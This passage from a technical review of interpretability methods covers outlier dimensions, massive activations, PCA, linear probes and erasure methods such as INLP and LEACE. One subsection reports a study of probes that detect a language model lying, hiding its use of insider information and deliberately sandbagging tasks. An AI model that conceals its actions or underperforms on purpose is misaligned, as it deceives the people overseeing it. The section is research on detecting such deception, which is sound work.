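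Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight newer models. Each had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand. Setting these to zero reduced Qwen-14B's accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%, and Pythia-12B's from 43.0% to 34.3%. Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions also made almost no difference.

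Macocco and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the outlier dimensions. Pythia-12B then predicted just 195 different tokens across 50,000 texts, and in 15,272 cases its prediction was "the". So most of these models use their outlier dimensions, but mainly to favour common words, whatever the text is about.

PCA subtracts the average of each dimension, so an outlier dimension that is always large but hardly changes adds almost nothing to the variance and won't dominate a PCA plot. Researchers usually compute cosine similarity without subtracting the average, so such a dimension affects it more.

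Massive activations are a bigger problem for PCA because only some tokens have them. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction, the rest have values near 0, and every other direction has a variance of 1. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, that direction accounts for 71% of the variance. A plot of all the tokens would show a small group far from a dense cluster of all the others. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves more generally that if the first token's vector is much larger than the rest, there must be one dominant direction.

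Massive activations do have a function. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention among the tokens, and when it has nothing useful to add, it can put most of it on a token that contributes little, called an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they give the affected tokens nearly constant representations, which work like extra model parameters and help create attention sinks. Changing the model's normalisation can suppress massive activations while preserving the sinks, so even this function does not require the large variance.

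*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan) measured the effect in the middle layers of ten models. The first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Such a large share makes explained variance a poor test of how well a simplified description matches the activations. One of the paper's sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but the first component alone held about 99.89%, and the autoencoder missed 33% of the remaining 0.11%.

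The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% without the first token, because massive activations also occur at other tokens. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was over 90% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. Studies that take every activation vector from the same kind of token may avoid much of the problem, since subtracting the average removes a massive activation that all the vectors share.

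Delisle and Tan's remedy was to subtract the first component before training the autoencoder and add it back before passing the result to the language model. This reduced the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. It also made the autoencoder's most important features much more reproducible. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared after retraining with a different random start rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.

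They also tested whether the features were better for changing a model's behaviour. They patched five of the top 50 features to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, but not when another noun did. With the original ranking, this never worked in Pythia-1.4B. When they excluded features that pointed partly along the first component, it worked in 31.9% of cases. The improvement was smaller in GPT-2 (9.0%) and Qwen-2.5-7B (4.2%). Excluding these features therefore helps, but does not solve the problem of finding the right ones.

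A property that a linear probe can read may be missing from the largest principal components, even when no single component dominates. *Fresh in memory* (2025) finetuned a language model on one dataset and then another, and a linear probe on the activations could distinguish test examples from the two datasets. The first component held less than 7% of the variance and the second less than 6%, and the two datasets overlapped completely when plotted on these components. This is not very surprising, since the plot left out at least 87% of the variance.

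### When variance does matter

Features with high variance can influence what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their small networks, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. They tested the classifiers on examples where only one feature predicted the label. The classifiers relied on the two features about equally if both had been weak predictors, but much more on the easy one if both had been strong. This is likely because a feature with a larger gap between its class averages needs smaller weights to produce the same output, so gradient descent uses it sooner.

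Features with low variance can also be fragile. Suppose the activations have equal noise in every direction, with a standard deviation half the gap between the hard feature's averages. A readout would then be 84% accurate for the hard feature and 99.9% accurate for the easy feature, whose gap is 3.2 times as large. If a network has to tolerate such noise, it helps to give its most important features more variance. But noise is rarely equal in every direction, and the low-variance unit in the worked example had very little noise.

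Removing large components can change what a language model does. In a case study in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the first component at layer 12 made a model answer a multiple-choice question directly, without its usual format. Removing the first three made it discuss each option in turn. This is a single example, and removing the same components at other layers did not have these effects.

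Lampinen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Thomas Fel and others examined ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Simpler features tended to matter more for those networks' decisions, although complex ones also contributed. Variance and importance may therefore be correlated in realistic networks, even though the small networks show that a feature can account for more variance without being more important.

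Ignoring variance altogether would create a different bias. The small networks had two outputs, and each depended on one direction of the 64-dimensional last hidden layer, so changes in the other 62 dimensions affected neither output. A researcher who treated all dimensions as equally important would spend most of their time on noise. Lampinen and colleagues therefore accept that large components are a reasonable place to look, but warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter just as much.

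Interventions only partly solve this problem. Steering can confirm that a large component affects the output, but researchers usually choose what to steer from a plot or a probe, so they are unlikely to test a feature that neither reveals. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask another's contribution and make the first look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a network's behaviour as completely as possible, because behaviour that the known features cannot explain is a sign that something is missing.

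### Homomorphic encryption

In principle, the link between what a system computes and how its internal states look can be much weaker still. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

A small version of RSA, an older encryption method, shows how this is possible for multiplication. To encrypt a number, cube it and take the remainder after dividing by 33. This turns 2 into 8, and 4 into 31. Someone who sees only the encrypted numbers can multiply 8 by 31 to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. That is the encrypted form of 8, the product of 2 and 4. Fully homomorphic schemes can do the same for any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

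At every step, such a system contains all the information it needs, but in a form designed to be unreadable without the key. Neither the largest components nor a linear probe would reveal what it was calculating. A system can therefore compute with a feature without representing it readably, so the failure of both methods cannot prove that a feature is absent.

The example is not evidence that trained networks work like this. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues think that similar constraints may push networks towards simpler representations. A network with a linear output layer would also have to decrypt its answer by the last hidden layer.

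## Whether an accurate probe shows how a network organises its inputs

A linear probe can predict a property from the activations of a network that has learned nothing about that property. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence about how a network organises its inputs only if it is higher than it would be without that learning.

### How many labelings a hyperplane can separate

A linear probe separates two classes with a hyperplane, the flat boundary where w·a + b = 0. There are 2^p ways to split p points into two classes, and in 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of them a hyperplane can separate perfectly. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives the result for hyperplanes through the origin in N dimensions:

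C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

The points have to be in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

The proof adds one point at a time. Take a split of the first p points that a hyperplane can separate. The new point falls on one side of that hyperplane, so at least one way of extending the split also works. Both ways work if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny tilt can put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so there are C(p, N − 1) splits of this kind. Therefore C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and repeating this step from a single point, which can go on either side, gives the formula.

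A probe's offset b works like a weight on an extra unit that always equals 1, so a probe on d units has N = d + 1. With two units and four points at the corners of a square, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible splits. The other two splits put one pair of diagonally opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class. The colour of an Othello disc splits the four combinations of its two underlying features in this way.

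If points in N dimensions are in general position, a hyperplane can separate every two-class labeling of up to N points and exactly half the labelings of 2N points. When N is large, the share falls sharply around 2N points. The birth-year study by Emneby and colleagues had 8,000 activation vectors of 4,096 numbers each. If they are in general position, a hyperplane can separate about 98.5% of their two-class labelings. With 9,000 vectors, it could separate fewer than one in 10^16.

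Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theorem to data that lie on a lower-dimensional shape. For points on a flat 50-dimensional subspace, most splits become impossible beyond 100 points, however many units the layer has. The limit depends on how many directions the data span, so even a one-dimensional curve can allow many more splits if every stretch of it bends into new directions.

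Cover's theorem casts doubt only on scores from the training examples, since a probe that has fitted arbitrary labels will fail on new ones.

### Readouts from untrained networks

Testing on new examples does not address another argument, which concerns networks with random weights. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht (2007) passed data through randomly chosen functions and fitted a linear model to the results. This approach beat more elaborate methods on large classification and regression tasks.

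Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply the idea to probes. Suppose each unit of an untrained layer computes ψ(x, ω), where x is the input and ω stands for the unit's random weights. Many smooth properties z can be written as a weighted average over every unit the layer could have had:

z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ(x, ω).

A real layer has only d units, which are a random sample of the possible ones. A probe that gives each unit the weight β(ω)/d uses the average over this sample to estimate the average over all possible units. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest output a unit can have and R² is the average of β². R is small for properties that change gradually with the input and large for those that change abruptly.

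The probe approximates the property for every input, so it will also score well on held-out data. But the argument only shows that good weights exist. Finding them still takes enough labeled examples, and a complicated property may need far more units than any real layer has.

Experiments on language models show that probes on a trained network are not always measurably more accurate than probes on an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using each layer of the language model BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. The probes on the real BERT were much more accurate than guessing, but a statistical test could not distinguish their accuracy from that of probes on the random copies at any layer. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did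 better than those on the random copies.

BERT's other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because the comparison measures only what training adds. Even random layers preserve much of the information about which words are in the text, and the words alone are good clues to both properties. The comparison complements the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, which keep the trained network and randomise the labels.

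Principal components can also correlate with a label by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested each component at each layer of an untrained BERT, and some correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations, but a researcher who looks through many plots for an interesting one is making many comparisons without such a correction.

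### Linear world models

Kutluozen and colleagues define a "linear world model" to describe what people often take an accurate probe to show. Let z be a list of properties, such as the positions of objects in an image, rescaled to be uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The activation vector is then

a = Wz + μ + ε,

where W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant vector and ε is whatever part of the activations has no correlation with the properties. The network has a linear world model of these properties if the variance of ε is small compared with that of Wz. The activations are then little more than a linear image of the properties. At the other extreme, which the paper calls a kernel machine, a probe can still read the properties, but most of the variance has nothing to do with them.

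The paper proposes three tests to tell these apart. One of them, reverse R squared, predicts the activations from the properties, the opposite of what a probe does, and measures the share of the activations' total variance that the properties explain. The idea comes from neuroscience, where *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) used it to compare artificial networks with monkey brains. Other researchers had measured only how well the networks predict brain activity. Predictions between two monkeys' brains were about equally accurate in both directions, but predictions between networks and brains were not.

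In the worked example of true and false statements, truth moves each of the two units by 1 on either side of the centre. It therefore accounts for 2 of the total variance of 102.04, which gives a reverse R squared of 0.02. The optimal probe still has an ordinary, or forward, R squared of 0.96.

The reverse R squared for r independent properties cannot exceed the fraction of variance explained by the network's first r principal components. This is because a linear image of r properties fills at most r dimensions, and no r dimensions hold more variance than the first r components. In the worked example, the ceiling for a single property is 0.99, so truth accounts for only 2% of the variance that a single property could.

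Spectral concentration measures how close the leading components are to being linear functions of the properties. It is the average share of variance that the properties explain in each of the first r components, after the components are rescaled to equal variance. In the worked example, it is 0.01.

The third test, transfer, fits a probe to images in one visual style and applies it to images in another. If the network represents position independently of style, the probe's readout direction should still predict position.

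Reverse R squared depends on the inputs as well as the network. In the variant of the worked example where the sentences have similar lengths, it rises from 0.02 to 0.87 and spectral concentration rises from 0.01 to 0.93, while forward R squared only rises from 0.96 to 0.97. The network is the same in both cases, so whether it has a "linear world model" of truth depends on which sentences the researcher collects.

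### A network trained to report two numbers

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on small networks for which they knew the right answer. Each input was a point in a square, described by two numbers. The networks received only 256 random cosine waves computed from the point. One network was untrained. The other two learned to report the two numbers through a linear readout, one with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and one without. These are the results for networks with 1,024 units:

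| Network | Forward R squared | Reverse R squared |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 |

A probe could read both numbers almost perfectly from the untrained network once the network had about 100 units, but its activations were arranged very differently from those of the network trained with weight decay. With weight decay, the first two principal components held 99.6% of the variance, and plotting them neatly reproduced the original square. In the untrained network, they held 25%, and the square appeared folded over on itself.

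Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters because reading a low-variance direction takes large readout weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training should favour directions with more variance. This is plausible, but they penalised every weight in the network, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the readout.

The other two tests were worse at distinguishing trained from untrained networks when the networks were wide. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 with 4 units to 0.71 with 1,024. Because there was only one style of input, the third test trained the probe on points near the centre of the square and tested it on points further out. The untrained network again came close to the trained ones at large widths.

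### Vision models

For pretrained models, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of simple drawings that each contain four people and two animals. Twelve numbers give their positions. The same layout can appear in either of two styles, an underwater scene or a Western one, and there are 10,000 images in each. The main model was DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, which summarises each image in a vector of 768 numbers. They compared it with untrained copies:

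| Measure | DINOv3 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R squared, fixed ridge penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R squared, tuned ridge penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R squared | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling, underwater style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The forward comparison depends heavily on the ridge penalty. The untrained network's activations have much less variance, so the same penalty restricts its probe more. Tuning the penalty doubles that probe's score.

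DINOv3 falls between the two extremes. A probe recovers the positions accurately, and they explain far more of the variance than in an untrained network, but only about a third of what they could. The variance they explain is concentrated in the larger components, though not only in the very largest. It takes 17 components to hold 90% of it, compared with 55 to 59 in untrained copies. A researcher who plotted two components would probably miss much of the information about position.

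The results for transfer between styles are mixed. When Kutluozen and colleagues averaged DINOv3's vectors for all parts of an image, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For an untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. They stress that the trained network kept its advantage when the style changed. However, the probe became much less accurate. On the summary vector, even after they rescaled its predictions to suit the new style, it explained only 16% of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other, compared with 1% to 2% for untrained copies.

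Five other vision transformers also had a higher reverse R squared than their untrained copies on SVG-World. Pretraining barely improved transfer in one of them, CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Its correlation across styles was 0.34, against 0.31 for the untrained copy. Among three sizes of DINOv3, forward R squared rose from 0.86 in the smallest to 0.91 in the largest, while reverse R squared fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The positions were thus easier to read from larger models but accounted for a smaller share of the variance, possibly because larger models represent more about each image.

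Photographs gave similar results. For 40 labeled attributes of 20,000 celebrity faces, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, and untrained networks reached 7% to 11%.

### Where untrained networks score higher

The comparison reverses on some simpler benchmarks. In dSprites, a collection of plain shapes on an empty background, forward R squared was 0.42 for DINOv3 and 0.16 for untrained copies, but reverse R squared was 0.09 for DINOv3 and 0.61 for the untrained copies. In 3D Shapes, which shows a single object in a bare room, forward R squared was 0.96 for both, but reverse R squared was 0.11 for DINOv3 and 0.67 for the untrained copies.

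The untrained networks score highly here because their representations stay close to the input. When an image contains a single object, the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse R squared of 0.84. An untrained network that mostly passes this variation along will look like a linear world model without having learned anything, so a high score does not prove that a network has learned such a model.

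DINOv3 clearly organises its activations around the positions more than a random network does, but comparing it with raw pixels gives only weak evidence that its activations are more organised around the positions than the input images are. Shrunk to 32 by 32, the SVG-World images give a forward R squared of 0.995 and reach 42% of their ceiling. DINOv3's summary vector reaches 31% when averaged over both styles, and its averaged vectors reach 47%.

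The scores also depend on how researchers encode the properties. On 3D Shapes, DINOv3 had a much lower reverse R squared than its untrained copies when cyclic properties such as angles were encoded as sines and cosines, but a slightly higher one when they were encoded as plain numbers. The difference between trained and untrained networks changed sign with the encoding in two of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that reverse R squared is meaningful only for a fully specified set of properties, and warn against using it to rank models.

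Two of the tests also share a limitation with principal components. They measure variance, so they can give a low score to a feature that the network uses. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, for example, would have a reverse R squared of about 0.05, even though the networks used it. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that their tests underrate properties stored in low-variance directions or along a curve, and did not intervene on any of the networks to test whether low-scoring properties mattered.

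Their results therefore count more against one interpretation of a probe than against probing itself. A forward R squared of 0.88 is good evidence that the next layer could read an object's position, but not that DINOv3 mainly sorts these images by position.

### Encoding probes

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, apply a similar reversal to models of language and speech. Their "encoding probe" uses ridge regression to predict activations from several sets of features at once. They then remove one set, refit the probe, and measure how much less of the variance it explains.

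The encoding probe can compare features that ordinary probes cannot rank. In the speech model wav2vec2, a linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at its best layer, and the speech sound with 70.3%. These accuracies don't show which feature matters more in the model's representations, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. At every layer, removing the speech sounds from the encoding probe left more variance unexplained than removing the speaker's identity.

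The contrast was sharper in a version that Shen and colleagues finetuned to recognise speakers. In its last few layers, the speaker's identity accounted for nearly all the variance that the features explained, and removing the speech sounds made almost no difference. Yet an ordinary probe identified the sounds in those layers well above the baseline. A version finetuned to transcribe speech showed the opposite pattern. A probe could still identify the speaker, but the speaker's identity contributed very little to the explained variance.

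Encoding probes can also help separate the effects of correlated features, such as a word's part of speech and the word itself. Shen and colleagues predicted BERT's activations from word embeddings and syntactic features together. Removing either set of features left more variance unexplained, though removing the word embeddings had the larger effect. They conclude that BERT represents syntax beyond what the words alone convey.

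That conclusion is probably right, but the test did not fully isolate syntax. The syntactic features included each word's position in the sentence and the length of the sentence. BERT adds a position vector to every token, so part of the "syntactic" contribution may just be position. The word embeddings were also the same in every context, so the syntactic features could be standing in for differences in meaning. Shen and colleagues warn that larger and richer sets of features tend to explain more, so the rankings call for caution.

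The finetuned speech models give some support for starting with the largest components, because the features that accounted for the most variance in each model were the ones it had been trained to predict.

### Deception probes on new data

How a network organises its inputs matters in practice partly because a readout might fail when the inputs change. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this with probes for detecting deception by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on role-play scenarios in which the model could lie, and tested them on three other datasets. In one, the model acts as a trader and may or may not admit to having used insider information. In another, it has already hidden its use of insider information and has to confirm that it did nothing wrong. The third covers sandbagging, in which the model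 deliberately does badly on some tasks.

Removing ambiguous answers left 231 training examples. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can separate 231 points in general position whatever their labels. A huge number of probes can therefore classify the training examples perfectly, and there is no reason to expect most of them to work on other data.

Yoo and Skapars projected the activations onto the first 100 principal components of the training data. Probes trained directly on the three new datasets still reached an AUROC of between 0.87 and 0.95, so the information was present in all three. They then searched for a small set of components on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer to a new dataset. At each step, they added the component that most improved the AUROC on part of that dataset, and they measured the result on the rest.

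| Probe trained on role-play | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Between 8 and 15 components were enough. On the remaining dataset, the confirmation of innocence, the original probe already reached 0.874, and most methods did about equally well.

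Probes that used the same number of components, but took those with the most variance, did far worse on the two datasets in the table. This rules out the explanation that any probe with fewer weights would transfer better. It also counts against treating the largest components as the most meaningful. Only two of the 13 components selected for the insider trading reports were among the first 12, and none of the seven selected for the confirmations were.

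The result doesn't support the probe's own readout direction either. Ten of the 15 components that contributed most to the role-play probe were among the first 12, and restricting the probe to the components that contributed most did not make it transfer better. Even choosing the components that best separated honest from deceptive answers in the new dataset did not work reliably, and on sandbagging it did worse than chance. A likely reason is that a component can separate the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, so the weights learned from role-play have the wrong sign for the new dataset.

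The search used labels from the new datasets, so it shows that a transferable set of components exists but not how to find one in advance. Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without those labels, by having another language model describe each component from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it and rate how likely it was to indicate deception elsewhere. The 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap for the insider trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging. The model described one of them as a contrast between denying something and giving details about it. Many of the lower-rated components seemed to depend on particular phrases, such as an explicit "no".

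The study covers one layer of one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the chosen components affect the model's behaviour. Still, it suggests a sensible way to combine the two methods. Researchers can use principal components to get a manageable set of directions, then use probes with labels from more than one setting to choose which to keep, with little regard to their order by variance.

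### Cues in the text

A probe may also detect something so close to the prompt's wording that the network's activations are hardly needed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested for this by training classifiers on the text alone. The task was to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that use similarly alarming words.

On XSTest, the benchmark that supplied the training data, the best text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728. Linear probes on four language models reached 0.878 to 0.931, so they were clearly using more than individual words or pairs of words. On OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors, the text classifier fell to 0.640 and the probes to between 0.669 and 0.840. For one model, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.03, too small to be sure it was real.

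The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. The paper concludes that the probes respond to apparent harmfulness. They had learned to distinguish the two classes in XSTest, but much of what they had learned no longer worked when other people wrote the harmless prompts.

A text classifier is a useful baseline because researchers can use it without guessing which shortcut the probe might take. But it detects only the shortcuts it can learn itself. For example, a probe could use a cue that depends on the word order of a whole sentence, which a classifier based on single words and pairs of words would miss.

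### New combinations of features

A probe that fails on new data can wrongly suggest that a network does not represent a feature linearly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem under superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose a layer with two units stores three features by adding (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for rain and (−1, −1) for music. All the training texts mention either a cat and rain, giving (1, 1), or rain and music, giving (−1, 0). A mean-difference probe for "cat" has weights (2, 1), so the two kinds of text score 3 and −2. With a cut-off of 0.5, halfway between those scores, the probe classifies every training text correctly. But a text with a cat and music has activations (0, −1) and a score of −1, so the probe wrongly classifies it as having no cat.

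Weights of (2, −1) with the same cut-off would classify all three combinations correctly. The training texts provide no reason to prefer these weights, because rain appears in every text and cats never appear with music. New test examples containing only the combinations seen in training would not reveal the problem either.

With many features, a good linear probe may not exist. For a million features of which 100 are active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear method about 20,000. These estimates leave out constant factors, so they are rough, but a typical residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, which falls between them. In their simulations, a nonlinear method that was given the direction of every feature recovered the features almost perfectly, even in new combinations. Learning those directions from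 the activations was much harder, and the methods they tried failed when the number of features became large.

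## How many directions a linear readout depends on

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a binary string was odd or even. A linear probe could read the answer almost perfectly from one direction of a network's 128-dimensional activations. But after Jiang removed that direction, a new probe could usually read the answer just as well from what remained. In one type of network, Jiang had to remove an average of 66 directions before probes did no better than chance.

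It is therefore ambiguous to ask how many directions hold a property. A researcher could want to know any of the following:

- how many directions a fitted probe reads;
- how many of the largest principal components a probe needs;
- how many directions to remove before every linear probe fails;
- how many directions the network itself needs.

### Directions a fitted probe reads

A probe for K classes usually computes one score per class, w_k·a + b_k, and picks the class with the highest score. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change which is highest, and it doesn't change the probabilities that logistic regression computes from the scores. We can therefore subtract the last class's score from all of them, which leaves

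(w₁ − w_K)·a + (b₁ − b_K), …, (w_{K−1} − w_K)·a + (b_{K−1} − b_K), 0.

The last score is now always 0, so the prediction depends on the activations only through K − 1 weighted sums. The probe therefore depends on at most K − 1 directions, and changing the activations perpendicular to all of them doesn't change its prediction. A probe for a two-class property depends on one direction, even in a layer with thousands of units. A linear regression that predicts latitude and longitude computes two weighted sums, so it depends on at most two directions.

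A probe may need fewer directions than this limit allows. Hewitt and Liang's probe for 45 part-of-speech tags could depend on up to 44 directions, but it did almost as well with 10.

The limit also doesn't make the directions unique. Suppose two units each hold an exact copy of a label y, which is 1 or −1. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict the label perfectly. If we train a least-squares probe by gradient descent, each update is a multiple of an activation vector, either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so it changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. Starting weights of (0.5, −0.5) therefore end at (1, 0), and (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1). Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can thus produce perpendicular directions that make identical predictions. A small ridge penalty makes the two weights equal regardless of where they start.

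With real activations, the direction also depends on the fitting method and the data. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* compared probes that distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine found almost the same direction. On questions from Reddit, the mean difference was nearly as accurate as these two trained probes, but its cosine similarity with them was only about 0.5. It also ranked the questions differently by how rhetorical they were. Only about 40% of the questions in its top fifth were also in the top fifth for the trained probes.

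The directions of probes trained on Twitter and probes trained on Reddit were even less similar, with cosines of about 0.2 to 0.4, but each probe still had an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other dataset. The Reddit mean-difference direction ranked long arguments built around rhetorical questions highest, while the Twitter one ranked short interjections such as "Wait, what?" highly. Here the different directions seem to reflect different kinds of rhetorical question rather than copies of the same information.

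### Leading components a probe needs

Researchers can also train a probe on only the k largest principal components and measure how its accuracy changes with k. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) did this with Llama-2 models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They recorded activations for news headlines and for the names of places, historical figures and artworks, and trained ridge probes to predict each one's location or date. For 39,585 places around the world, a probe on the largest model reached an R squared of 0.911 on held-out names. A nonlinear probe did only slightly better, at 0.926.

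Each of these probes had thousands of weights per coordinate, so Gurnee and Tegmark repeated the test on the largest principal components, using a hundred to a thousand times fewer weights. They also measured rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the true order, and found that it rose much faster than R squared as they added components. They concluded that space and time account for enough variance to appear in the top dozen components, but that the probe needs more components to convert the model's coordinates into degrees or years.

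A distorted scale could produce such a gap. If a component held the cube of a coordinate spread evenly between −1 and 1, it would rank every place correctly, giving a rank correlation of 1, but the best linear prediction from it would have an R squared of only 0.84. Further components could then correct the distortion. But some of the gap arises because R squared is the square of an ordinary correlation. For bell-shaped data with a correlation of 0.7, R squared is 0.49 and the rank correlation is 0.68, even without any distortion. The gap is therefore weaker evidence for an internal coordinate system than it first appears.

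The first several components mainly separated types of entity, such as cities and natural landmarks. This helps explain why the probes needed more than two or three components to read two coordinates.

A single readout direction can also combine many features. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and no representation of latitude. A probe could still predict latitude with the weights

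w = 46 × (France direction) + 62 × (Norway direction) − 25 × (Australia direction) + …,

which give every place the approximate latitude of its country. The probe would read one direction, but that direction would depend on about 200 yes-or-no features, and only the probe would contain any geography.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predictions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for places in the held-out countries. The probe put those countries in roughly the right direction relative to others, but not in the right position. A sum of unrelated country directions would not explain why the direction was roughly right, because the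 probe would have no weight for a new country.

They call the result weak evidence that the model represents location explicitly, since the model could instead have features for larger regions. The results for the largest components don't rule this out either, because a few regional features could put places in roughly the right order. For New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to the error from guessing.

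Two studies from 2026 found that probes needed few principal components. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, 64 components were enough for the mean-difference probes. The paper argues that later components should add little for other probes too, because the 64th held well below 1% of the variance. But a thousand more components holding 0.05% each would together hold half of the variance.

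In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) varied the number of components the probes used from 4 to 64. The probes read Qwen3-1.7B's activations just before it answered factual questions and predicted outcomes such as whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. For each outcome, the best accuracy at any layer varied by no more than five percentage points across that range. Two components were enough to distinguish refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always predicting a wrong answer.

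Using few components was sensible because there were only 549 refusals and wrong answers, so a probe on all 2,048 dimensions could probably have fitted any labels. But a flat curve between 4 and 64 components doesn't show that later components contain nothing useful, since the last component was the useful one in the original worked example.

### Removing one readout after another

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) as a way to remove protected attributes, such as gender, from a network's representations. For a two-class attribute, it works as follows:

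1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute.
2. Remove the probe's readout direction from every activation vector.
3. Train a new probe on the result.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.

With more classes, each round removes all the directions the probe uses. Several rounds are usually needed because other directions often still carry part of the information.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues turned this into a causal test called amnesic probing. They put the altered activations back into the running network and measured how its behaviour changed. Because removing any directions can do damage, they compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. If erasing the attribute did much more harm, they concluded that the network had been using it.

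The number of INLP rounds can overstate how many directions hold the attribute, because much of that number can come from the method. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed gender information from word vectors by projecting out one direction, the difference between two class averages. This blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the relationships between other words less.

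### Equal class averages

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for erasure. If every class has the same average activation vector, no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the activations.

Call the shared average m, and take any probe with weights w and offset b. Its average score within every class is w·m + b. Squared error and the loss used in logistic regression are both convex, so the probe's average loss within each class is at least as large as the loss at that average score. A constant probe that gives every input the score w·m + b therefore does at least as well on each class. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear probe does better than a constant.

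The differences between K class averages span at most K − 1 dimensions, so removing K − 1 directions is always enough to prevent a linear readout of the class. For 18 part-of-speech classes, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some information that probes could read.

An example with two units shows why removing readouts is less efficient. The class averages are again (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the noise now has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the first unit and 0.1 on the second. The optimal readout S⁻¹d is (2/0.04, 2/0.01) = (50, 200), which points along (1, 4) and classifies almost perfectly.

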